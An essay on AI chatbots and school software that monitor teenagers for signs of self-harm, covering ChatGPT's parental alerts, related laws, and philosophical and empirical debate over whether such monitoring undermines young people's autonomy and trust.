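# Protective AI monitoring of users and the autonomy it is meant to protect

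## What protective monitoring is and how current systems work

Protective monitoring means observing a person's activity mainly to protect them from harm. Nurses do it when they check on a suicidal patient every 15 minutes, and parents do it when they search a child's phone for signs of grooming. Software now does much of it too. In many American school districts, a program scans the essays, emails and chat messages that pupils write on their school accounts. Since September 2025, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has offered to alert parents when a teenager's conversations suggest danger. Meta has followed, and Google seems to be preparing to. A growing number of US states require chatbot companies to have a procedure for users in crisis.

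### The parts of a protective monitor

A protective monitor includes people as well as a program. It involves a person being watched, a watcher, the data the watcher uses, a response and usually a recipient, who learns what the monitor found. In ChatGPT's case, the person watched is a teenager, the watcher is OpenAI, the data are conversations and the recipient is a parent. In other systems, the recipient may be a school, a contact the user has chosen or a police force. A company employee who reads a flagged chat is also a recipient, though easily overlooked. An alert is a message to a recipient that the user may be in danger. The response is what people then do, from talking with the user at home to sending an ambulance.

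These parts can vary independently. For example, the same chat message could lead to a call from a friend or a visit from the police, depending only on whom the watcher alerts.

A monitoring system is protective if it exists to prevent harm to the person it watches, whatever else its operator does with the data. Most systems that watch people have other purposes. An employer logs keystrokes to catch employees who aren't working, an advertising network tracks browsing to sell things, and an airport scans each passenger to protect the others.

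Real systems often monitor users for other people's safety as well as their own. A school that scans pupils' writing for suicidal thoughts will usually also scan it for threats against classmates, and may punish pupils for what it finds. OpenAI now alerts parents when it bans a teenager's account over violence, which it presents as a way to get the teenager adult support, although other people's safety is also at stake. The word "mainly" in the definition allows for these mixed systems, which include some of the hardest cases.

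### ChatGPT's parental notifications

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on 2 September 2025 and released them on 29 September. Yu (2025), in *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*, reported that the announcement came the month after a California family sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT played a role in their son's suicide. California has since named a law after the son, Adam Raine.

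Parents receive nothing until their account is linked to their teenager's. Under the current rules, set out in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company also moves users into a teenage version of ChatGPT when its software estimates that they are under 18. That move does not by itself give a parent any alerts.

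From there the process runs through five stages.

Protective monitoring doesn't require a new system for collecting data. A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so the company already has the messages and can also use them to protect the user.

Software then automatically flags conversations that show signs the teenager may be thinking of self-harm. OpenAI warns that it will not catch everything, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers got no alerts from newly linked accounts on which they discussed suicide.

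OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing parental controls* (2025), says that a small team of specially trained people will review each flagged situation and contact the parent if they see signs of acute distress. Human review is meant to filter out false alarms, such as poems, school essays and bad jokes. It also means that a stranger reads at least enough of what the teenager wrote to make a judgement before any parent hears of it.

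The fourth stage is the alert, which goes out by email, text message or push notification. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. OpenAI says they are not real-time monitoring. At launch, the company acknowledged that it would sometimes send an alert when there was no real danger, but said it preferred this to staying silent.

OpenAI leaves intervention largely to the parent. It advises parents to check in with the teenager, ask about immediate safety, listen without judgement, help them reach someone they trust or a professional, and call the emergency services if the danger looks immediate. When the controls launched, OpenAI was still working out when it should contact the police or emergency services itself.

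Alerts at first covered self-harm, but the list of triggers has grown. An update dated 13 July 2026 in OpenAI's *隆重介紹家長控制* (2025), the Chinese-language edition of the launch announcement, extended alerts to cases in which the company bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. OpenAI said it did not intend these to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. These exceptions show how much ordinary teenage conversation resembles what can set off an alert. On 18 August, the company said it would add alerts about eating disorders. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that they were due within weeks, and OpenAI's current rules include them.

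The three triggers work somewhat differently. Trained reviewers assess concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before an alert goes out, but OpenAI says the review behind an account ban "may differ". Eating-disorder alerts apply only to the ordinary chat product, not to ChatGPT Work or the coding tool Codex. Self-harm is a familiar kind of emergency, whereas the newer eating-disorder trigger covers behaviour that "may be associated with" disordered eating and could signal a health concern. That standard is looser and presumably applies to more people.

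### What a linked parent can and cannot see

The teenager's privacy under these controls depends almost entirely on whether parents only receive alerts or can also read the conversations, a distinction that popular accounts tend to blur.

A linked parent can see and change settings for reduced sensitive content, the use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models, saved memories, voice, image generation, the health feature, study mode and certain internet functions. The parent can also set quiet hours when ChatGPT will not work. The teenager can see these settings but cannot change them. Alerts to the parent include a brief description of the type of concern, information about any account ban, and links to sources of help. OpenAI also notifies the parent if the teenager unlinks the accounts.

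The parent cannot see:

- any conversation, transcript or chat history, whether or not there has been an alert;
- what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT at a given moment;
- conversations in the health feature, or any health data that the teenager has connected to it.

OpenAI's support staff will not release a transcript to a parent who has received an alert, even on request. A father may therefore learn that reviewers had a serious concern about self-harm but nothing about what his daughter wrote. This protects her privacy, but he has to start a difficult conversation knowing almost nothing, and he cannot judge whether the reviewers were right.

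Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, which also ends the alerts. If the teenager ends it, the parent is notified. The link also ends when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. Adults have an optional feature, Trusted Contact, which lets them choose one person whom OpenAI may notify if it identifies a serious concern about suicide. This choice makes Trusted Contact rather different from the teenage arrangement, even if the underlying software is much the same.

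### School monitoring software

Schools used protective monitoring well before chatbot companies did. The best-known example is Gaggle, an American company that sells monitoring software to school districts. The district decides to install the software and provides the accounts that it scans.

School monitoring software collects a broader range of material than ChatGPT does. Gaggle scans the email, documents and chat messages in pupils' school accounts, including at night and at weekends. Much of that writing is addressed to a teacher or friend, and some of it to nobody. Competing products such as GoGuardian and Securly can also monitor searches and web pages on school devices. Gaggle's software flags passages that suggest self-harm, violence, bullying, drug use or sexual content. Company reviewers check the flagged passages and discard those they consider harmless. If they think the matter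 is serious, they notify staff the school has designated, by telephone when the danger seems immediate. A counsellor or head teacher then decides how to respond, which may mean talking to the pupil, ringing the parents or, in some cases, disciplining the pupil.

School monitoring follows the same sequence as OpenAI's system, but a school employee who receives an alert typically sees the flagged passage, while a ChatGPT parent sees only a category of concern. Pupils, unlike teenagers on ChatGPT, are not asked to accept an invitation and cannot unlink their accounts. The school also has rules to enforce, so it could see a pupil who writes about drinking to cope with a bereavement either as someone who needs help or as someone to discipline for drinking.

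### Other companies

In February 2026, Instagram said it would alert parents whose children repeatedly search for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm, but only if the parents are enrolled in its supervision programme (Ortutay, 2026). In July, Instagram's owner, Meta, extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), the chatbot alerts are live for supervising parents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and will reach the rest of the world by the end of the year. Vikhyat notes in *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm* that a person reviews every alert before it goes out.

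Google has launched nothing comparable for its chatbot, Gemini. But Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found unfinished text for a banner in a November version of Google's Android app. The banner tells young users that safety notifications are on and that a parent will be notified of chats about self-harm. Features found this way are not always released.

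### What the law requires

Laws on chatbots and crises mostly require less than these companies already do. New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, according to the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a hotline or crisis text line. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referrals they made, without any personal information about users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

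SB 243 does not require operators to notify a parent, and neither does New York's duty of referral, which has the operator give the user a telephone number and lets the user decide whether to call. A monitor of this kind watches and responds to the user without reporting to anyone else.

Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Both laws include self-harm protocols. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, twelve states had enacted such laws by mid-2026.

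California has since gone further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 and whose main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify the parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. Notifying the parent is an option where the accounts are linked and doing so does not risk serious harm to the child, and the operator must then tell the child that it is notifying the parent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text allows an operator to provide the crisis line instead. The operator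 must still notify a parent, if practicable, when it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed as a result of the conversations.

An earlier version of the bill, from June, required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours whenever a child's account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). Legislators later narrowed the conditions for notice and added the alternative.

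The law also requires operators to tell linked children, in age-appropriate language, that a parent may hear about signs of risk. Once an operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat, it must keep for at least three years any conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm. Parents keep their existing right under California privacy law to request a child's personal information, so a parent refused by a company's support desk may have another way to ask.

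### The question of autonomy

Adam's Law lists a "highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights" alongside physical injury among the harms that operators must assess. Its drafters evidently thought that a child might need protection from a chatbot company's prying as well as from its chatbot. Three concepts help explain what such prying might damage. Autonomy is the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them, and the exercise of that capacity. Paternalism is interfering with a person for their own good without their consent. Consent is permission that someone gives freely and with an adequate understanding of what they are permitting.

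Defenders of protective monitoring can argue that it protects autonomy. A teenager who dies at sixteen never gets to form or pursue adult aims, and someone in acute distress may be unable to act on the aims they already have. Yet Schenck, looking at Google's draft banner, wondered whether telling teenagers about the alerts might stop them from mentioning their troubles. Monitoring justified by the user's autonomy could also reduce it even if no alert ever goes out, because a young person who writes with a possible reader in mind has lost a little of the freedom to think unobserved.

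## Autonomy, and the argument that protective monitoring defeats itself

People who disagree about whether a monitor can damage the thing it protects often mean different things by autonomy.

### Three senses of autonomy

Autonomy can mean the capacity to run one's own life, which comes in degrees, grows through childhood and can shrink with illness or drink. It can also mean the exercise of that capacity, which a prisoner may have almost no chance of even if the capacity itself is intact. Third, it can mean a right to decide, a moral claim on others to leave certain choices to the person concerned, whether or not she makes them well. For example, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however silly the reason. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, drew much the same distinctions in *Harm to Self* (1986) and included a fourth sense, autonomy as an ideal of character,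 which matters less here.

Monitoring can separately affect a person's exercise of autonomy, her capacity for it and her right to decide for herself. A sixteen-year-old who types a question about self-harm, then deletes it because her mother might get an alert, has exercised less autonomy in that moment. One deleted question doesn't reduce her capacity, but years of deleting them might leave her less practised at thinking through trouble. If her school began scanning her account without asking her, it arguably infringed her right to decide, even if she never changes what she writes. Monitoring could also save her life, and so preserve her capacity for autonomy, while infringing that right every day.

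People disagree about how much right a sixteen-year-old has to make their own decisions. *Special Agents*, an essay on parental authority, points out that the way parents ordinarily treat children would count as "paternalistic oppression" between adults. If children are persons, then, parents' authority needs a justification. Most people think it has one, but a justification that rests on immaturity weakens as the child matures, and many of these systems monitor teenagers.

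### The child's open future

Children also have an interest in the autonomy they don't yet have. Feinberg's essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) argues that they hold some adult rights in trust. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a later paper on Feinberg's view, calls these "autonomy rights in escrow". Someone who cut off a baby's legs before it could walk would already be violating its future right to walk. A trustee protects these rights until the child can use them, partly from the child's own actions and partly, it seems, from the parents'.

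This idea supports both sides of the argument about monitoring. A trustee who stops a fifteen-year-old from killing himself keeps the boy's future open. But a trustee can also diminish what he holds in trust. A young man who reaches eighteen without ever having handled a quarrel, a crush or a bad night without an adult reading his messages has all his options formally open but little practice in choosing among them. Feinberg wanted children to enter adulthood with as many opportunities as possible, but that aim doesn't settle how to weigh a small chance of losing all of them against a near certainty of narrowing them slightly.

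### The self-defeat argument

The case against protective monitoring can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. What justifies a protective monitor is that it protects the user's autonomy.
2. Autonomy needs some unobserved room in which to think, experiment and make mistakes.
3. Monitoring removes that room.
4. The autonomy lost in this way exceeds the autonomy that the monitor protects.

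The monitor therefore fails by its own standard, which is a much stronger objection than saying that monitoring has drawbacks. Seat belts, for example, restrict people a little without defeating their own purpose.

The argument has a conceptual and a causal version, which critics of monitoring tend to conflate. In the conceptual version, being watched without your agreement is itself a loss of autonomy, whatever its effects. In the causal version, people who know or suspect they are being watched behave differently, and may in time become worse at directing themselves. Reflection might establish the conceptual claim, but the causal claim needs evidence about actual people.

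Many defenders of monitoring would reject premise 1. A father who turns on ChatGPT's alerts mostly wants his daughter to stay alive and out of pain, and these things matter regardless of autonomy. People protect newborn babies, who have no autonomy. If welfare is the justification for monitoring, the loss of autonomy may outweigh the benefit, but the monitoring isn't self-defeating.

That reply works, but a defender who relies on welfare alone gives up the easiest way to justify interfering with someone for her own good, which is that it restores her ability to choose. Such interference is hardest to justify when she is choosing perfectly well, and the loss matters more the older the user is. So premise 1 is probably false of monitoring small children and at least partly true of monitoring a seventeen-year-old.

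### Why autonomy might need privacy

Premise 2 has a long history in the philosophy of privacy. Stanley Benn's "Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons" (1971) based the case for privacy on respect for people as choosers. Someone who becomes aware of an observer starts to see herself through the observer's eyes, as an object with a certain appearance, and her project changes as a result. For Benn, an observer who ignores her wishes about being watched fails to treat her as someone with a project of her own.

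Jeffrey Reiman went further in "Privacy, Intimacy, and Personhood" (1976), describing privacy as a social ritual through which a group shows a member that his existence is his own. Children learn to think of their thoughts and bodies as their own partly because other people knock, look away and leave their diaries shut. On this account, privacy helps create the person who later makes autonomous choices, so taking it from young people would do more damage than taking it from adults whose sense of self has already formed.

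The philosopher Kay Mathiesen applied this kind of reasoning to parents, arguing that they ought not to monitor which sites their children visit or what messages they exchange. In Mathiesen's view, children have a right to privacy from their parents because privacy respects the capacities they have now and helps them develop the capacities for autonomy and relationships that they will need. A more serious obligation can outweigh this right. Mathiesen also did not want it written into law, because enforcing privacy against parents would probably do families more harm than good.

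One objection is that for most of history people lived in one or two rooms, in villages where everyone knew everyone's business, and it would be strange to conclude that none of them directed their own lives. Reiman can answer that crowded households have their own rituals of not looking and not mentioning. That seems right, but it weakens the premise, because people may need others to agree to leave some matters alone, rather than hours when nobody can see them.

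Another difficulty is that supervision can build competence. A learner driver experiments and makes mistakes beside an instructor who has a second brake pedal, and she becomes more able to drive alone. But the instructor tells her what she did wrong, lets her stall the car, and stops coming once she passes the test. A monitor that stays silent until it detects an emergency teaches the user nothing in the meantime, so the example supports some kinds of supervision much more than others.

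However, the argument is weakest in the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Premise 2 is plausible only if *some* unobserved room is enough. For premise 3 to hold, monitoring must then take away all of that room, or at least too much of it. A teenager whose mother may receive a ChatGPT alert still has her friends, a paper notebook and the walk home. Most single monitors leave plenty of room, but their effects add up. If the school scans her essays, the chatbot company scans her chats and her parents track her phone, each can truthfully say that the others leave her some room, and yet she may have little left.

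### The secret watcher

A thought experiment separates the two versions of the argument. A stranger reads everything a woman writes for a year, including her messages, drafts and private notes. He never acts on any of it or tells anyone. She never finds out, and she lives exactly as she would have without him.

On the causal version, there is no loss here, because her behaviour has not changed. Most people still feel that he has wronged her. Benn's explanation was that a secret observer deceives a person about her own situation. She chooses her words in the belief that she is writing in private, and he deliberately keeps that false belief in place. Tony Doyle disagreed in "Privacy and Perfect Voyeurism" (2009). He argued that watching someone is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it, and that voyeurism deserves punishment because of the grave harm it does when people find out.

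Benn is right, but only in one sense of autonomy. The woman's capacity is intact, and she exercises it all year, though the stranger frustrates her aim of keeping certain things to herself. He has mainly taken away her right to decide who reads her words. That is a wrong, but it is not enough for the self-defeat argument. A school that monitors pupils to protect their capacity for autonomy does not undermine that goal by infringing their right to decide. To show that monitoring does undermine it, a critic has to return to the causal version of the argument.

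The example also implies a trade-off for designers. Keeping the monitor secret prevents the causal harm, since people don't change their behaviour in response to a watcher they don't know about, but it fully deceives them. Telling them about the monitor removes the deception but gives them a reason to hold back.

### Whether watching changes what people do

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something lawful because they fear the consequences if others see it. For decades the idea rested largely on intuition. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, noted that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of the theory, admitted in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

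Penney, also a legal scholar, saw an opportunity to test them in June 2013, when newspapers began reporting on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles matching the terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, among them "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney added up the views for each month and fitted a model of this form:

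views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

Here "after" is 0 before the revelations and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the revelations, β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards. A chilling effect would make β₂ negative, and a lasting one would make β₃ negative too.

Once Penney excluded the article on Hamas, whose traffic had soared during two conflicts in Gaza, both the immediate change in views and the later trend were negative. Views of the other 47 articles fell at once by about 694,000 a month, or just under 25 per cent. They had been rising by about 41,000 each month, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 each month. Wikipedia as a whole also lost 15 per cent of its views that June, so roughly ten percentage points of the immediate drop are left to attribute to surveillance.

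Penney then compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with articles on domestic security agencies, which should have worried readers less. Traffic to the sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent and to the security articles by 19 per cent, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Correcting for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's changed the drops to 25 and 7 per cent. The sensitive articles lost more traffic under both methods, as expected, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the method.

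The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney as an expert in its lawsuit against the NSA, and the US Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond to the study. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013. Pooled views, excluding the article on Hamas, peaked in April. The model allows for only one turning point, which Penney had set in June. When Salzberg moved it to May, the model showed a reversal in May. The comparison articles had also been following different trends before June, which makes them poor controls. Figures for 2015 to 2018 showed no lasting decline.

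Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, defended pooling the articles as standard practice. In a survey, 415 internet users rated the individual articles Salzberg had highlighted, such as those on Pakistan and Nigeria, among the least sensitive. Views of the most sensitive articles, including "car bomb" and "improvised explosive device", did fit a drop in June. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, answered that Penney's new graphs showed the fall starting in May, and that a cause cannot come after its effect. The April 2013 Boston Marathon bombings were one possible reason for the earlier peak.

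A more sympathetic review, The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), praised the study's care but noted that it counted only desktop views while readers were moving to their phones. That move might explain some of the later decline, but it is unlikely to explain a sudden drop in one month.

The objection about timing is the most damaging. If interest in terrorism surged after a bombing and then faded, the drop would look a lot like a chilling effect in June. Penney's survey isn't decisive either. It asked people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, and the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the unlikely side. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, in which Penney looks back on the research, calls the findings "clear and compelling evidence", but they are better described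 as suggestive.

Later experiments avoid the timing problem by randomly assigning who thinks about surveillance. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. At each of 19 prompts, the researchers randomly determined whether a participant would see an account of how companies or governments collect people's data. After seeing one, participants felt less comfortable than usual searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details. The earlier studies that Festic and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. In one experiment on 500 Austrian students, teaching students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour.

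*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a similar test in Kazakhstan, where speaking freely is more dangerous. Among 5,025 people, a reminder that the government could see online activity cut answers to politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The reduction was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not. Assuring participants that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference, so it may be easier to make people wary than to reassure them.

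These studies make it likely that people become a little more guarded when they know they are being watched, which supports the claim that watching reduces the *exercise* of autonomy. None of them measured the capacity for autonomy. One of the Swiss results is weak evidence against the idea that the damage builds up, because participants who saw more of the accounts over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer. But six weeks is short compared with an adolescence. Separate research covers what watched teenagers tell their parents.

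### Whether the loss exceeds what is protected

The usual reply to premise 4 is that a dead person has no autonomy left to respect. This is true, but it shows only that monitoring protects a great deal when it prevents a death, and most of the people monitored would have survived without it.

Let *p* be the chance that the monitor saves a particular user's life, *V* the future autonomy she would otherwise lose, and *c* the autonomy she loses by being monitored. Premise 4 is true for her if *c* is greater than *p* × *V*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in 10,000 and that she has sixty years of self-directed life ahead. The expected gain is then about two days. Several years of writing with a possible reader in mind could easily take more autonomy from her than that. For a girl who has recently tried to kill herself, *p* might be one in a hundred, which raises the expected gain to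 about seven months. The same software might therefore be self-defeating for one pupil and well worth having for another.

Autonomy cannot really be measured in days, and anyone who treats the right to decide as a strict limit on what others may do will refuse to trade it this way. Still, the calculation shows why the truth of premise 4 varies from case to case, depending on how much danger the user is in, how often the monitor helps, and how intrusive it is.

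Many teenagers accept tracking. *Children's critical evaluation of parental mediation*, based on interviews in nine European countries, reports that children generally view their parents' involvement in their internet use positively, though they expect more independence and personal space as they mature. Acceptance makes it less likely that a parent is infringing the child's right to decide. It is less informative about the causal version, since a boy can be content with a monitor and still leave things out of what he writes.

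The other familiar reply is that an addict has already lost control of his choices, so watching him takes nothing away. Suppose a man who has twice gambled away his rent asks his sister one Sunday to watch his bank account and ring him whenever money goes to a betting firm. He is an addict, but he clearly has some autonomy left, because he is using it to make this request. Her watching takes away a little of his freedom to act unobserved, and it helps him do what he wants to do when he is thinking clearly. Whether he can call it off at two in the morning is a question about consent. On the Sunday, at least, he has chosen to be watched, and premise 4 looks false of him.

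Now suppose his sister decides that payments give too little warning. She starts reading his email and tracking his phone, because she thinks his moods and movements predict a relapse better than his bank statement does. She may be right, and she may catch a relapse sooner. But she also learns whom he is seeing, which jobs he has applied for and what he tells his friends about her, none of which he asked her to watch. Her motive and the harm she is trying to prevent haven't changed, but he has far less privacy, which makes the self-defeat argument harder to answer.

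## Trust and what young people tell those who watch them

If the gambler finds out that his sister has been reading his email, he will probably tell her less. She could then know less about him than before, because people mention things in conversation that they never put in writing. Parents who monitor teenagers run the same risk. Psychologists have studied this risk for twenty-five years, mostly by asking teenagers about parents who question them, set rules or snoop.

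### Whether checking is compatible with trust

To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their choices. A mother trusts her son if she leaves him home alone for a weekend knowing he could throw a party. If she first puts a camera in every room, she depends much less on what he chooses. By this definition, checking on someone reduces trust because it reduces vulnerability, and perfect checking would make trust impossible.

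But people usually trust each other with some things and not others. The same mother might trust her son to tell her the truth and still doubt that he would recognise a predator in a friendly stranger online. Depression isn't a choice either, so a parent can look out for it without doubting the child's honesty. Children can also trust parents who watch them. Ying, Ma and colleagues (2015) surveyed 3,349 pupils aged 12 to 15 for *Parental Monitoring, Parent-Adolescent Communication, and Adolescents’ Trust in Their Parents in China* and found that those whose parents monitored them more also trusted their parents more. A single survey can't show whether the monitoring or the trust came first, and a child who already trusts you is presumably easier to keep track of.

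The child's trust in the parent probably matters more for safety than the parent's trust in the child. A girl who has been cutting herself will tell her father only if she expects him not to shout, take away her phone or tell her grandmother. A father who trusts his daughter completely can therefore turn on a monitor and still lose her trust if he handles the first alert badly.

Checking on children also deprives parents of some evidence about whether they can trust them. If an app already shows the father where his daughter was on Saturday night, he never learns whether she would have told him, and she has no chance to prove that she would.

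### How parents come to know things

By the late 1990s, a large body of research seemed to show that teenagers whose parents monitored them got into less trouble, and experts urged parents to keep closer track. But most of these studies measured monitoring by asking teenagers how much their parents "really know" about where they went and what they did. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that such questions measure what parents know rather than what they do. A father may know where his son is because he asked, because he has a rule about it, or because the boy told him.

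Stattin and Kerr, in *Parental Monitoring* (2000), separated these possibilities in a survey of 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They separately measured parents' knowledge and three possible sources of it: disclosure (what teenagers told their parents about friends, school and evenings out), solicitation (how often parents asked) and control (rules, such as needing permission to stay out late on a weekday). Parents' knowledge came mainly from disclosure, which was also the source most closely linked to the teenagers' behaviour. Earlier researchers may therefore have classed many teenagers as well monitored because they told their parents a lot.

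This finding changed the field, but it has two weaknesses. First, Stattin and Kerr described their scale as a measure of voluntary disclosure, but according to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, only one of its questions tested whether the teenager was willing to tell. A teenager who answers parents grudgingly could score quite well on the rest. Second, asking may lead to some of the telling. Kiesner, Dishion and Poulin (2009) describe evidence that monitoring may work indirectly, by prompting disclosure that adds to what parents know. If so, an analysis that treats asking and telling as competing sources would credit telling with knowledge that began with a question.

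A survey taken at one time also can't establish the order of events. Kerr, Stattin and Burk's *A Reinterpretation of Parental Monitoring in Longitudinal Perspective* (2010) addressed this problem by following Swedish teenagers over time. Teenagers' disclosure again predicted what their parents later knew, while parents' questions and rules did not. Asking also did not predict more disclosure later. This suggests that parents have little control over their most useful source of information.

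### Whether asking makes teenagers talk

Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, found a more hopeful result. They surveyed 1,515 Swedish teenagers, aged 13 on average at the start, once a year for three years, and compared each teenager with their own usual level rather than with other teenagers. When parents asked more than usual, their teenager disclosed more than usual a year later, and when the teenager disclosed more, the parents asked more the following year. Changes in rules predicted neither more nor less disclosure.

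Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that a teenager who already talks to her parents is more likely to take a question as a sign of care, and that parents who get no answers may stop asking. The effects were small. A rise of one standard deviation in parents' asking went with a rise of about 0.17 standard deviations in teenagers' disclosure a year later, and the effect of disclosure on later asking was weaker still. All the measurements came from the teenagers. A third of them had left the study by the last survey, and those who left had disclosed slightly less at the start, so the study provides less evidence about the teenagers who most worry their parents.

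Results from a larger set of countries were less clear. Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, surveyed 1,215 teenagers in eight countries at ages 13, 15 and 16. They controlled for rules and for psychological control, which means manipulating a child through guilt or by withdrawing affection. In the main analysis, parents' questions did not predict how much teenagers later disclosed. But two of the five items on the disclosure scale were about keeping secrets. When the researchers dropped those two items, parents' questions predicted more disclosure at the next survey, by about 0.1 standard deviations. Questions may get teenagers to talk a little more without getting them to hide any less, which would make sense if people mostly talk about one set of things and hide another.

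Psychological control had a slight effect in the opposite direction. Teenagers who reported more of it at 13 felt more overcontrolled at 15, and those who felt overcontrolled disclosed less at 16. The pattern did not differ significantly between the more individualistic countries, such as Sweden and the United States, and the more collectivistic ones, such as Kenya and Thailand.

Results for separate groups are weaker still. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* analyses twelve cultural groups separately. Asking at age 13 predicted more disclosure at age 15 in only two of them, Black and Latino Americans. If asking had no effect in any group, twelve tests would still produce two or more significant results by chance about one time in eight.

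On balance, ordinary questions probably help a little, and nothing here suggests that they make teenagers say less. Digital tracking differs because it gets the information without asking them.

### Snooping and secrecy

*I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues, 2013), the best-known evidence that parental intrusion backfires, followed 497 Dutch teenagers and both their parents for three years. Teenagers who felt that their parents invaded their privacy had parents who reported knowing less about them a year later. The teenagers' growing secrecy partly explained this link for mothers but not for fathers. Hawk told Nautilus, in *Parents Shouldn't Spy on Their Kids*, that highly intrusive behaviour by parents "is ultimately going to backfire on them".

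That conclusion depends on comparing families, which can mislead. For example, two teenagers might rate their parents' nosiness and their own secrecy from 1 to 5, once in autumn and once in spring. Mia's rating for nosiness falls from 2 to 1, while her rating for secrecy rises from 1 to 2. Tom's rating for nosiness falls from 5 to 4, while his rating for secrecy rises from 4 to 5. Tom's ratings are both higher than Mia's, so nosiness and secrecy rise together across families, even though secrecy rose as nosiness fell for each teenager. Someone comparing Tom with Mia would expect Mia to become less secretive if her parents backed off, and would get the direction wrong. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

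Older studies mixed the two kinds of variation together. Newer ones, including the 2019 Swedish study, first remove each teenager's own average and then estimate something like this:

secrecy next time = *a* × secrecy now + *b* × nosiness now + error

Each score measures how far a teenager is above or below their own usual level. If *b* is positive, teenagers become more secretive than usual after a period when their parents seemed nosier than usual. Comparing teenagers with themselves removes the effect of stable differences between families, such as a child's temperament or a strict religious upbringing, but not the effect of things that change during the study. A new boyfriend might make a girl more secretive and her parents nosier in the same month, without either causing the other.

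*Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, by Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues, found this reversal in real families. The researchers gave 244 Dutch teenagers three questionnaires, three months apart. The older method gave the familiar result, with felt intrusion predicting slightly more secrecy. The researchers then separated differences between teenagers from changes within each teenager. Teenagers who generally felt more intruded upon were still much more secretive than others (a correlation of 0.65). But when teenagers became more secretive than usual, they felt less intruded upon three months later, and intrusion no longer significantly predicted secrecy. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that keeping secrets may help teenagers win some privacy. Another possible explanation is that parents who know less find less to pry into.

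*Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents* (Peng, Hawk and Wang, 2023) applied much the same method to 289 Chinese teenagers at six-month intervals and found nearly the opposite. When teenagers felt more intruded upon than usual, they later disclosed less and hid more, but their disclosure and secrecy did not predict how intruded upon they later felt. The results might differ because of the countries or the time between questionnaires, since an effect can change direction over time. Both samples were also small. The Dutch teenagers' silence may have been a way of coping with intrusion that began before the study, so I would put more weight on the Chinese result if someone had repeated it.

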